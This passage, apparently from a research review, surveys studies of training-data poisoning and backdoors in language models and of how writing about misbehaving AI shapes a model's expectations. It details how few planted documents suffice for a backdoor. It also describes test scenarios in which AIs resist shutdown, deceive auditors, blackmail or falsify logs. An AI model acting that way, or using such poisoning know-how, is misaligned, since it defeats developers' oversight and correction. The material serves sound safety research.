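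The upper limits also apply only to similar training. Slocum and colleagues' documents made up half of the final training set and came at the end, when little could overwrite them. The same 40,000 documents spread thinly through pretraining might have less effect, so the minimum there could be higher than anything in the table. On the other hand, these experiments counted a dose as successful when it changed a large share of a model's answers. Smaller doses might cause rare behavior that still matters to an operator, such as an assistant disabling its shutdown script once in a thousand times, which most of these tests would miss.

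## Why a fixed number of documents can be enough in a corpus of any size

In most experiments with synthetic documents, the planted texts were a large part of the training data. The three hundred pages are only one millionth of the corpus that contains them. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested whether such a small share can matter, in what they describe as the largest pretraining experiment of its kind. They planted a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase.

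### Seventy-two models

Each planted document contained some ordinary text, then a rare phrase, then random nonsense. A model that picked up the pattern would write normally until it reached the phrase, then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose this behavior because they could test for it in a base model, without first turning the model into an assistant.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They trained each of these eight combinations of model and corpus with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents at random positions, and repeated every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

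The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 passages with and without the phrase, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the phrase raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model and corpus size, but with 100 documents the fault did not appear. They tried no numbers in between, so the threshold for this fault lies somewhere between 100 and 250.

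The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows, for some of the runs, what share of the training text these documents made up and how far apart they were on average. The last row extends the arithmetic to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which is far outside the tested range.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Average distance between them | Fault appeared |
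|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.007% | 24 million tokens | Yes |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens | Yes |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million tokens | Yes |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens | Yes |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens | Yes |
| – | 15 trillion | 0.0000028% | 60 billion tokens | Not tested |

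The run with 13 billion parameters has about the same spacing as the three hundred pages in the invented case, so a model can learn something at that spacing.

The last row is much less certain. Its documents would be 60 billion tokens apart. Chang and colleagues estimate how far apart exposures can be before a model forgets each one before the next, and this spacing is close to their limit for large batches and well past their limit for smaller ones. But a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would probably have many more than 13 billion parameters, and would gain more from each exposure. We can't tell from these runs which effect would be larger.

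Larger models were mostly trained on larger corpora, so the fixed count could also reflect a minimum share of the corpus that depends on model size, like the one Gu and colleagues found for facts. The runs with half and double the usual text help to rule this out, because the model stayed the same size and 250 documents were still enough, but the corpus grew only fourfold between them.

### What the extra text does and does not dilute

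In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues used a single model, Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its training from halfway through the original run. This time the fault was a switch from English to German after the phrase. They varied the planted share over a wider range, from 0.1% to 5%, and found that how often the model switched depended on how many planted texts it had been trained on so far. Runs with a lower share had processed far more ordinary text by the time they reached the same number of planted texts, but the extra text made almost no difference.

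The amount of earlier training also made no difference. Pythia checkpoints from early in training, halfway through and near the end all learned the fault after about four batches made up entirely of planted texts.

Those four batches held more than 4,000 texts, because Pythia processes 1,024 at a time before adjusting its weights. When the researchers filled 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch with planted texts, the model needed more of them at the higher densities. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments that include planted texts, and that ten copies in one batch have less effect than one copy in each of ten batches. If they are right, the number of documents is a useful measure in a large corpus because scattered documents nearly all fall into different batches, which makes the number of documents nearly the same as the number of adjustments that include them.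 A few hundred pages about shutdown that reached a model together would then affect it less than the same pages scattered across batches.

The simplest explanation for the Pythia runs is that the other text was unrelated to the phrase, so training on it did not make the model unlearn what it had learned about the phrase. Larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples cannot explain these runs, because the model's size never changed.

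Where the other text does bear on the matter, share counts again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on text with a varying share of corrupted tokens, and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text in general. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed

rise ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it trains. By this formula a tiny share does almost no damage, however large the corpus. The shares they tested were larger than those in backdoor experiments, so the formula has not been checked at one part in a million.

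Their theory also suggests why a backdoor escapes this rule. Suppose that training has settled on the best weights for clean text, and somebody adds a small share ε of corrupted text. For a single weight, the new best value differs from the old one by

shift ≈ −ε × g ÷ h

where g is the pull of the corrupted text relative to the clean text, and h is the curvature, or how sharply the error on clean text rises as the weight moves away from its best value. As long as h is well above zero, a small ε means a small shift. But if the clean text never contains the rare phrase, a weight that matters only for that phrase can move without any cost, so h is close to zero and even a tiny ε can move the weight a long way.

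Halder and colleagues did not study backdoors, so applying the formula to them is an inference. They do argue that real models have very low curvature in many directions, and they use this to explain why their measured exponents are not the whole number that a simpler theory predicts.

The fault faded once the planted documents stopped, even without contrary text. Souly and colleagues kept training the German-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the success rate slowly fell. In one run it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, as Chang and colleagues had found for facts. The speed of the decline depended on how the planted texts had been mixed in, but the researchers had only three mixtures to compare and could not find a rule relating the two.

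### A few dozen examples in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment in fine-tuning with Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model. They trained it to refuse harmful requests except when a request contained the phrase. Again the number of planted examples decided the outcome, whether the training set contained 1,000 examples in all or 100,000. They had software search for a simple formula to describe the results, and it found

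success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the training set and β the number of planted examples. For a success rate of 80%, this works out to about 30 planted examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. The count is therefore nearly constant rather than exactly so. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so this one should not be stretched to much larger sets. For the Pythia runs, the best formula did not include the size of the data at all.

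GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German in more than 80% of tests after 50 to 90 examples, and this number was also about the same for training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. But it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, to a sixteenth. A hundredfold increase in ordinary data had changed it much less. So 250 is the number that worked for one fault under one set of training conditions, not a constant of language models.

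The order of the data also mattered, though the researchers could not explain why. Twenty planted examples were enough to teach Llama the fault at the start of fine-tuning, but not at the end, after it had trained on harmless requests. It needed fewer planted examples when it had seen fewer harmless requests first. The researchers suspect that the earlier training made the behaviour harder to learn, even though none of it contained the phrase. If unrelated examples can have this effect, examples of an AI shutting down when asked might have a stronger one.

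### A rare phrase and a common subject

In the backdoor experiments, the model had only one source of information about the phrase, and that information was consistent. In an ordinary corpus, the three hundred pages would compete with many accounts of software that stops when someone stops it. A model that predicts resistance will predict those accounts less accurately, so training on each one will correct it a little. The number of pages alone will not determine the outcome, which probably depends on how the pages compare with other text on the same subject.

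The phrase also separated the planted documents from everything else. Clarke and colleagues tested how much such separation matters by fine-tuning small models on lists of numbers. Some of the lists were written by a copy of the same model that had been told to answer only in German, and in those examples the user was called Michael. The trained models began to answer users called Michael in German, although the lists contained no German. When the researchers removed the names, the effect vanished in all nine versions, including some where it had been above 90%.

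The attacks also needed a minimum number of planted examples, about 500 for one model and a few thousand for another. The same share of planted examples could have a strong effect in a large training set and none in a small one, which supports Souly and colleagues' case for a fixed count. Two other findings fit a fixed count less well. Once a batch contained fewer than one planted example on average, adding more ordinary data weakened the effect. Clarke and colleagues also cite an earlier attack on preference training, the stage that rewards some answers over others. That attack failed when less than about 5% of the data was planted.

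The three hundred pages have no such phrase to set them apart. The closest equivalent is their subject, which the operator's message about going offline would have to bring up.

The response to the rare phrase is also simple, since the model only has to produce nonsense, whatever came before. Resisting shutdown takes a different form in each setting, such as delaying an answer, arguing with the operator or disabling a script, and a model has to work out which one fits. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more data.

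Their documents also showed the fault happening, so a model that could continue them correctly already had the fault. A model that never resists anything can still correctly continue a page about AI systems that resist shutdown. This difference between showing a behaviour and describing it may be the most important one, given how badly GPT-3 acted on 300 descriptions of a chatbot when it had seen no examples. Five hundred documents also usually failed to make Llama believe a false claim, which supports the same conclusion.

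A self-description might still need no more than 250 documents. Disabling a script is more complicated than writing gibberish, but a model has already learned a lot about machines that refuse to be switched off, whereas it has to learn the link between the rare phrase and gibberish from scratch. Souly and colleagues also looked for a fault that appeared reliably, while a much weaker effect would worry the developer in the invented case.

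### False beliefs with no trigger

Experiments that plant false beliefs in pretraining are more like teaching a model a self-description, because they use no special phrase and the rest of the corpus can contradict the beliefs. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first large one in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, came from planted documents. They then turned the models into chat assistants and tested them.

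The part without a trigger used 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons. The planted documents were dialogues in which an assistant always preferred one of the products, or always got the fact wrong. The tests used questions absent from training, and counted a success when the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the opposite one. The models favored the planted answers more than clean models did on both kinds of question. After all its chat training, one model with 7 billion parameters stated that Texas is smaller than California.

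If the planted text was divided evenly, each comparison got about a million tokens. This is at the lower end of the 1 to 5 million tokens at which Slocum and colleagues usually saw belief appear in fine-tuning, although planted text made up half of their corpus and only a thousandth of this one. The similarity may be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues did not try a smaller amount for beliefs, so less than a million tokens per comparison might also have been enough.

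They did try smaller amounts for a backdoor that produced gibberish, the kind Souly and colleagues later used. The backdoor clearly survived chat training when poisoned text made up 0.001% of the training text (a million tokens), but not when it made up 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues, who tested before any chat training, found that the limit was between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. The two results agree, but the earlier experiment could not have shown that the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share of the text, because every model in it trained on the same amount of text.

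A third kind of planted document was meant to make models comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. Even 100 million tokens of these documents, more than two hundred times as many as 250 documents contain, did not consistently make the finished assistants less safe. The models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour, or safety training may have removed it. Either way, an amount that is more than enough to teach one behaviour can be insufficient for another.

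In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) used much less text to plant false claims. They trained models with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters on The Pile, a public corpus, after replacing some of it with machine-written articles that averaged 600 tokens and contained harmful medical advice. The models then completed short openings about the risks, treatment or other aspects of a medical subject, and people reviewed the completions for harm.

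Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens increased harmful completions by 4.8%, according to a later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. The review also reports that scores on standard language tests did not change. With articles of that length, 0.001% is about 520 articles in the smaller model's corpus and about 1,750 in the larger one's.

The Pile contains a lot of medical research, so the planted articles had a lot of competing text. Yet they contained between 0.3 and 1 million tokens, close to the 420,000 in the study by Souly and colleagues.

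| Study | What the documents planted | Planted tokens | Share of the corpus | Competing text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a rare phrase | 420,000 | 0.00016% to 0.007% | Practically none | Text broke down after the phrase at every size |
| Zhang and colleagues, backdoor | Gibberish after a trigger | 1 million | 0.001% | Practically none | Fault survived chat training |
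| Zhang and colleagues, beliefs | Wrong or biased comparisons | 100 million | 0.1% | Plenty for well-known facts | Models leaned towards the planted answers |
| Alber and colleagues | Harmful medical advice | 0.3 to 1 million | 0.001% | Plenty | Harmful completions rose by 4.8% |

Similar amounts of planted text produced a reliable backdoor when nothing in the corpus contradicted it, but shifted the output only slightly when the corpus contradicted the planted medical claims. We would expect this if competing text weakens an effect without cancelling it. But the studies measured different things, and harmful medical advice is harder to identify precisely than gibberish, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

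It is also unclear what happens inside a model when planted text contradicts what it has already learned. *Layer of Truth* (2025) treats it as an open question whether repeated misinformation in later pretraining can overwrite a fact the model learned earlier. The medical models might have lost some correct knowledge, or they might have kept it and learned a second way of writing about the subject. If they kept it, which version they produce could depend on how a text begins. The same could be true of a model that has learned two accounts of how AI systems behave.

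### When AI becomes the rare phrase

The main reason to doubt that the backdoor result applies to self-descriptions is that other text competes with them, and a filter removes that text. In the invented corpus, where the clean-up also removed the reassuring documents, "AI system" could become almost as rare as the phrase in the experiments. By the curvature argument, the remaining pages could then move the model further than a much larger number of similar pages would in an ordinary corpus.

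A strict filter leaves fewer harmful pages, but also less text to contradict those that remain. The experiments do not show which effect is larger. That depends partly on which documents the filter misses. If it lets through the same fraction of harmful and harmless documents, their ratio stays the same and only the numbers fall. If it catches technical articles more easily than novels, the remaining text could be more harmful per page than the text it removed.

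The developer therefore can't dismiss the three hundred pages just because they are only a millionth of the corpus. Documents of one kind reliably changed a 13-billion-parameter model when they made up 0.00016% of its training data, and false medical claims had a measurable effect at 0.001%, even though the corpus also contained a large medical literature.

But the developer has no reason to treat 250 as the number of pages about AI to stay below. In the experiment, 250 documents taught a model to write gibberish after a phrase, and 100 did not. This is no evidence that 100 pages about AI are harmless, and it doesn't mean that 300 would make an assistant resist shutdown. Finding the number for descriptions of AI would take the same kind of experiment, with descriptions in place of gibberish and different amounts of other text about AI in the corpus.

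## Pretraining on general writing about AI

Tice and colleagues came close to running that experiment. They trained language models from scratch on web text, varied what the text contained about AI, and tested how the models predicted an AI would act. Like the three hundred pages, the documents they added described how AI systems behave and contained no trigger phrase. But they added hundreds of thousands or millions of documents, so their results are better evidence on whether such text matters than on how little of it is enough.

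### A self-fulfilling prophecy

The experiment tested an argument that Turner published in March 2025 under the name "self-fulfilling misalignment". A model is misaligned if it acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. Turner's hypothesis is that a model learns to expect such behaviour from writing about AI, such as essays on AI with bad goals, and then acts that way once it learns from a prompt or post-training that it is an AI.

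Tice and colleagues define a base model's alignment prior as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that the model draws from when prompted to act as a particular persona. A model can therefore have different priors for "an AI assistant" and for a pirate.

Training text may not be the only cause of misalignment. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards, and a capable model might work this out for itself. If an ordinary model resists shutdown, the cause could be this reasoning or the stories about AI in its training data. Comparing it with a model trained without those stories could help to show which.

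### Four versions of one corpus

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. The midtraining text included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, to make the models familiar with the format of the test. There were four main versions:

- Unfiltered: the text with its natural amount of writing about AI.
- Filtered: the same text with most writing about AI removed.
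- Bad examples added: the unfiltered text plus machine-written documents about AIs that misbehave, with about 5 billion tokens of them in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining.
- Good examples added: the unfiltered text plus the same amount about AIs that behave well.

The added documents made up about 1% of the text at each stage.

The filter removed any document that contained one of 221 terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models". It also removed documents that combined a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", with a word from a second list, such as "kills" or "dangerous". This flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. The researchers replaced the removed documents with repeats of randomly chosen remaining ones, so that both corpora were the same size.

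They designed the list to catch all 230 documents in a hand-labelled set that showed AIs or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. Those documents are too few to show how much the list missed in a whole corpus. Catching them all required a crude list. Its terms included "transformer", and it removed many pages about software, biology and military affairs, as well as sober and favourable writing about AI. The filtered model was therefore trained on little writing about AI of any kind, and on less than usual about several other subjects.

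The added documents were based on the test's own questions. For each of 2,671 questions, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the harmful action and about 2,800 in which it takes the good one. The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. In one pair, an AI that checks code finds a security flaw. In the harmful version it reports the code as safe because it wants to avoid an audit, and in the good version it reports the flaw. The models were instructed to explain why the AI acted as it did, how its preferences led to the choice, and why it would not take the other action.

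### A choice between two answers

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test questions from essays, blog posts and podcast transcripts about AI safety. In one question, an independent oversight body can shut the model down in an emergency. The model's operators want it to find a way to keep running even if the shutdown signal comes, because an attacker might send a false one. The model can refuse and report the request, or it can develop measures to stay in operation, which counts as misaligned.

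A further 1,503 questions were based on an AI safety textbook. The researchers generated no documents for these, so they could check whether the effect extended beyond the situations in the training text. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, and both cover subjects such as deception and the pursuit of power, so the two sets are not very different.

A capable model can easily identify the harmful answers, although they usually come with a plausible reason. GPT-5.2 chose them less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A few questions are doubtful, such as one where withholding ideas that could help researchers create particularly dangerous models counts as misaligned.

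When a question offers only two answers, a model can pick the harmful one without having to generate the idea, be able to carry it out, or choose it over the many ordinary things an assistant could do. The operator's notice about six o'clock doesn't list the harmful action as an option. A score of 9% therefore doesn't mean the model has a 9% chance of disabling a shutdown script.

A model that guesses will score about 50%. A model that always picks the first answer will too, because the researchers asked each question with the answers in both orders. A score near 50% may therefore mean that a model has no clear expectation about AI rather than a moderately bad one.

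### What the four models chose

The table shows how often each base model chose the harmful answer, when told that it was an AI.

| Text about AI in the corpus | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering lowered the rate by 14 percentage points on the first set and 18 on the second. This is direct evidence that the writing about AI in an ordinary corpus can affect how a model predicts an AI will behave, although the filter also removed other text. The unfiltered model tended more than the others to choose options by their position, which pulls a score towards 50%, so this may account for part of the difference.

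Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000. The margins of error they report, mostly one or two points, measure variation from the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers, but not from training the same model again. Chance variation in training might explain a difference of 6 points, but is unlikely to explain one of 36.

A personality test gives another reason to doubt that the filtered model's lower score reflects good character. The filtered model did worse than the unfiltered one on questions about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers think its answers were closer to chance because it had a poor idea of how an AI should behave. A few pages about AI left in the training data might easily change such weak expectations, but the experiment did not test this.

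### Why more bad examples changed so little

Adding good examples lowered the rate by 36 points, but adding as many bad ones raised it by only 6, and not at all on the held-out questions. An obvious explanation is that the model had already learned what it could from the bad examples in the original text. The filter flagged roughly 50 billion tokens of that text, so another 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples would add only about a tenth.

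But this doesn't fit the results of adding only 500 million tokens of the documents, either in midtraining or in the short extra stage at the end.

| Documents added | When | Tokens added | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad examples | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 40% |
| Bad examples | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67% | 60% |
| Bad examples | Extra stage at the end | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 68% |
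| Good examples | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 6% |
| Good examples | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 4% |
| Good examples | Extra stage at the end | 0.5 billion | 1% | 1% |

With a tenth as many bad examples, the rate still rose by 22 points or more. The corpus contained the same naturally occurring writing about AI as before, so this writing had not already raised the rate to its maximum.

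Timing alone doesn't explain the difference either. The model trained on bad examples throughout and the model trained on them only in midtraining had the same midtraining text, including 500 million tokens of bad examples. The main difference in their training was that the first model had already been trained on another 5 billion tokens of them. It chose the harmful answer less often, despite being trained on eleven times as much text about misbehaving AI.

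The model trained on bad examples throughout began midtraining with a higher rate of harmful answers. That rate fell substantially over the first 2,000 steps, although bad examples still made up the same share of its training text. Tice and colleagues found no obvious mistake in their setup that would explain the drop. Midtraining also introduced the multiple-choice questions, so part of the drop may come from the model learning how to take the test.

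These results do not distinguish between three possible explanations. First, the model may have learned in pretraining to recognise these documents as a genre. Millions of machine-written case studies share a style, and a model that recognises the style can predict bad behaviour in those documents without expecting the same from AIs elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues deliberately used a similar effect by putting a tag at the start of each document. Second, documents the model could already predict well may have changed its weights less in midtraining than new ones did. Third, the results may be due to chance, since each version was trained only once and the text came in a different order.

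Good examples probably had more effect than bad ones because the original corpus contained so few good ones. When the researchers collected documents to test their filter, they found that natural writing about well-behaved AI was rare. The good examples therefore gave the model detailed accounts of something it had seldom read about, while the bad ones repeated a familiar theme. The good examples may have outweighed a far larger amount of other text about AI because they dealt directly with the situations in the test. The other text included a lot about machine learning and robots that had no bearing on whether an AI should deceive its developers.

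### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, and the researchers tested them with different system prompts. The table gives the rates for the questions with matching documents.

| Text about AI in the corpus | No system prompt | "You are an AI assistant" | Told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 35% | 41% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
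| Bad examples throughout | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad examples in midtraining | 45% | 47% | 42% |
| Bad examples at the end | 46% | 48% | 43% |
| Good examples throughout | 13% | 12% | 9% |
| Good examples in midtraining | 24% | 20% | 14% |
| Good examples at the end | 15% | 14% | 9% |

Post-training narrowed the differences without removing them. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the harmful answer 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples throughout.

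The second column offers some support for Turner's hypothesis. Telling the unfiltered model that it was an AI assistant raised its rate by 6 points, but made almost no difference to the filtered model. On the held-out questions, the unfiltered model went from 29% to 39% and the filtered one from 25% to 26%. This fits the idea that the word "AI" brought out expectations that only the unfiltered model had learned. But the rate for Llama 2, an ordinary model of similar size tested for comparison, fell from 44% to 30%, so the same words can have a good effect after other training.

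The model trained on bad examples throughout ended up with a lower rate than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on a lot of text about bad behaviour may make it easier to train a model out of that behaviour later, as other researchers have reported for toxic language. When a model has a clear internal representation of deception, post-training has something specific to suppress. But adding bad examples late still left a model worse than the unfiltered one. Whether such text helps or harms may therefore depend on when it appears in training, which a count of bad pages would not capture.

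According to the paper, adding good examples only in midtraining, roughly the last tenth of base-model training, captures most of the benefit for base models, and for post-trained models when the prompt asks for good behaviour. For post-trained models without a system prompt, midtraining alone gave a reduction of 11 points, compared with 22 for good examples throughout. The extra stage at the end gave a reduction of 20 points.

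The researchers also trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice tasks, and the models' rates stayed about the same. But good examples did not reliably protect the models against harmful training. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, all four main models began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

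The post-training was simpler than that of commercial models. It did not include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and its safety examples mostly taught the model to refuse dangerous or offensive requests, not to accept shutdown or be honest with its developers. More targeted training might have reduced the differences further. OpenAI has since tested the same documents.

### Removing bad descriptions or adding good ones

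Tice and colleagues conclude that developers should add good examples rather than try to remove every bad one. A base model trained on the filtered corpus plus good examples chose the harmful answer 4% of the time, compared with 9% for one trained on the unfiltered corpus plus the same examples. After post-training, with the prompt for good behaviour, the rates were 7% and 9%. They don't think the gain from filtering justifies the effort of filtering a large corpus and the loss of useful text.

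The comparison favours the good examples, though, because they described the situations in the test, while the filter removed text about AI indiscriminately. The large effect on the held-out questions shows that the models did more than memorise answers to particular questions. But the held-out questions concerned similar dilemmas, so good examples might do less to reduce a kind of misbehaviour that nobody thought to write about.

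Less closely matched text did much worse. The researchers tried 5,219 long stories featuring good AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories contained 881 million tokens, more than the 500 million of good examples used in midtraining, but lowered the rate far less. Another 28,872 stories, about a virtuous character identified by a special token, were also much less effective. The researchers suspect that much of a story is plot and scenery, leaving less text about what the AI does and why. They also think a model of this size may be unable to apply an example from an everyday adventure to a decision about deceiving its developers.

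Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, reduced misbehaviour with only 14 million tokens of fiction. Their stories followed a detailed account of one character, and they used a Claude base model, which was probably much more capable. Token counts are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the text describes and which model is trained on it.

Adding good examples also doesn't suit a developer who wants to limit what a model learns about AI. Documents that show an AI rejecting a harmful plan often describe the plan and its attractions. The model may then behave better, but it has also been trained on thousands of accounts of how an AI could deceive its overseers. Tice and colleagues accept that filtering is still useful, for example to keep a model from learning how developers monitor its written reasoning.

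Each method reduced general ability only slightly. Adding good examples to the unfiltered corpus lowered the average score on seven standard tests by 2 to 4 points, and filtering alone lowered it by about 1 point.

### The smallest dose was half a billion tokens

The smallest set of bad examples in the experiment was more than 1,600 times as long as the three hundred pages. It contained roughly 680,000 documents, or about 250 per test question if divided evenly. Documents written for one question could also affect the answers to others, so it is misleading to compare the 250 with the similar number of documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment. A model trained on 250 accounts of an AI evading shutdown was also trained on hundreds of thousands of documents about AIs that lie, seek power or sabotage their successors.

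Tice and colleagues tested their models every 8.4 billion tokens during midtraining and found that most reached roughly their final rates fairly early. They take this as some evidence that much less data would have had a similar effect. By the first test, a model had been trained on about 84 million tokens of added documents, which is still 280 times the length of the three hundred pages.

The same late additions made up 1% of the midtraining text and half of the extra stage. With a share fifty times larger, the rate for bad examples rose only from 67% to 73.5%. This suggests that the number of documents matters more than their share of the surrounding text, as it did for backdoors. The comparison is rough, however, because the extra stage also came later, and even the 1% share was ten thousand times that of the three hundred pages.

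The filtered model comes closest to the invented case, since filtering removed most of the writing about AI from its corpus. It chose the harmful answer less often than the unfiltered model, so any harm from the remaining text did not outweigh the benefit of filtering. But it still did so 31% of the time. Some of those answers could come from leftover descriptions of bad AIs, and others from guessing or from what the model had read about people. Separating these causes would take a second filtered model with even less text about AI, or one with a known number of pages about bad AIs put back.

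The paper gives no misalignment rates for a filtered corpus with bad examples added. Research on descriptions of AI in the early and middle stages of training has continued in papers such as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). To answer the developer's question, researchers would have to add bad descriptions to a filtered corpus in steps, from a few hundred pages to hundreds of thousands. They would also need to train several models at each step, because the effect of a few hundred pages could easily be smaller than the difference between two runs on the same text.

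## What later training keeps and what it erases

Even an experiment that added bad descriptions in small steps would give a number for only one way of training a model. Suppose the effect is proportional to the number of pages, and chat training then removes nine-tenths of it. A developer who trains this way could leave three thousand pages in the corpus instead of three hundred for the same final effect. But if the chat training misses some situations, the original number still applies in those. If it rewards what the pages describe, fewer pages would produce the same effect.

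Tice and colleagues' models still differed after post-training, but that post-training didn't include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which developers use to train models to reason through hard problems. OpenAI repeated the experiment with that stage added.

### Good and bad examples before reasoning training

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Korbak, Raymond and colleagues started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about AIs that behave well and another on 230,000 about AIs that behave badly. Each set contained about 340 million tokens, more than a thousand times as much text as the three hundred pages. A third copy received neither set. All three then went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement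 learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect.

On the multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues had used to generate the documents, the model trained on good examples chose best of the three and the one trained on bad examples chose worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the questions based on a textbook. All three models also chose the good answer much more often than the original models had. During reinforcement learning, the score of the model trained on bad examples rose and then fell again, so the effect of those examples did not steadily fade.

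The two sets of documents led to mostly similar results in seven chat tests, which included tests of deception in conversations taken from ChatGPT, willingness to remove safety checks, and compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models. The model trained on good examples did better in a blackmail scenario, while the one trained on bad examples did better in a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well as the third model on all seven tests.

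In the last group of tests, the models carried out tasks. Some tested whether the models would secretly break rules or underperform on purpose, and others were programming problems that the models could pass only by cheating. The average scores of the three models did not differ significantly. The model trained on good examples did best on a test about falsifying logs but worst on one about checking a long document.

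Korbak and colleagues suggest that both sets of documents taught the model more clearly what good and bad AI behaviour look like, which could have helped it learn good behaviour faster in reinforcement learning, whichever set it was trained on. They did not test this. The third model also had less training overall, and nobody trained a copy on 340 million tokens of text on other subjects, so the benefit might come partly from the extra text.

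The documents may also have taught the models to recognise tests. Many of the documents describe an AI in a contrived situation with a tempting bad option, much like the tests do. A model that recognised a test could behave well in it without being any safer elsewhere. OpenAI lists this as a question for later work, along with whether 340 million tokens were too few and whether midtraining was too late.

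The blackmail scenario is the chat test closest to the operator's notice about six o'clock, because it threatens the model with replacement. In that test, even the model trained on bad examples did no worse than the one trained on neither set. If so much text about misbehaving AIs did no visible harm there, three hundred similar pages probably wouldn't either after the same training. But these averages could miss a rare lapse, and there would be far less other text about AI to offset the pages than there was to offset the documents.

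### What ordinary chat training removes

The effect of a smaller set of documents can fade quickly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, generated about 2,500 documents that linked being a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant with compassion for animals. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model, on these documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Then they trained both on ordinary conversations unrelated to animals. A third model graded the answers to 26 questions about animal welfare.

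| Ordinary conversations afterwards | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' lead fell from 36 points to half a point. Most of the fall came from a drop in the document-trained model's score, but the other model's score also rose by 11 points, for reasons Brazilek and Tidmarsh could not fully explain. Both models had learned about compassion for animals, so the loss of the lead doesn't prove that the documents' effect had gone. In a separate test, after chat training, models trained on the animal documents were still more compassionate towards people than models trained on documents about urban density.

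The kind of later training also mattered. In another experiment, with 5,400 documents per model, fine-tuning on ordinary conversations greatly reduced the compassion score, but reinforcement learning that rewarded generally helpful answers did not. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites research that may explain this. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers and tends to leave it close to the original. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate answers written by someone else, which may change it much more than the task requires. OpenAI's models went through both, so their results can't show which of the two made the differences fade.

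Brazilek and Tidmarsh noticed that their result conflicts with Tice and colleagues' finding that the effects of documents survive fine-tuning. They suggest that the order of training explains the conflict, because they added documents to models that already had chat training. That explanation does not fit the experiment with 5,400 documents, which started from a base model. The amount of text may also explain it, since Tice and colleagues added at least hundreds of thousands of documents, and an effect produced by a few thousand may be easier to overwrite. If so, later training would raise the smallest number of documents that causes harm most where that number was already low.

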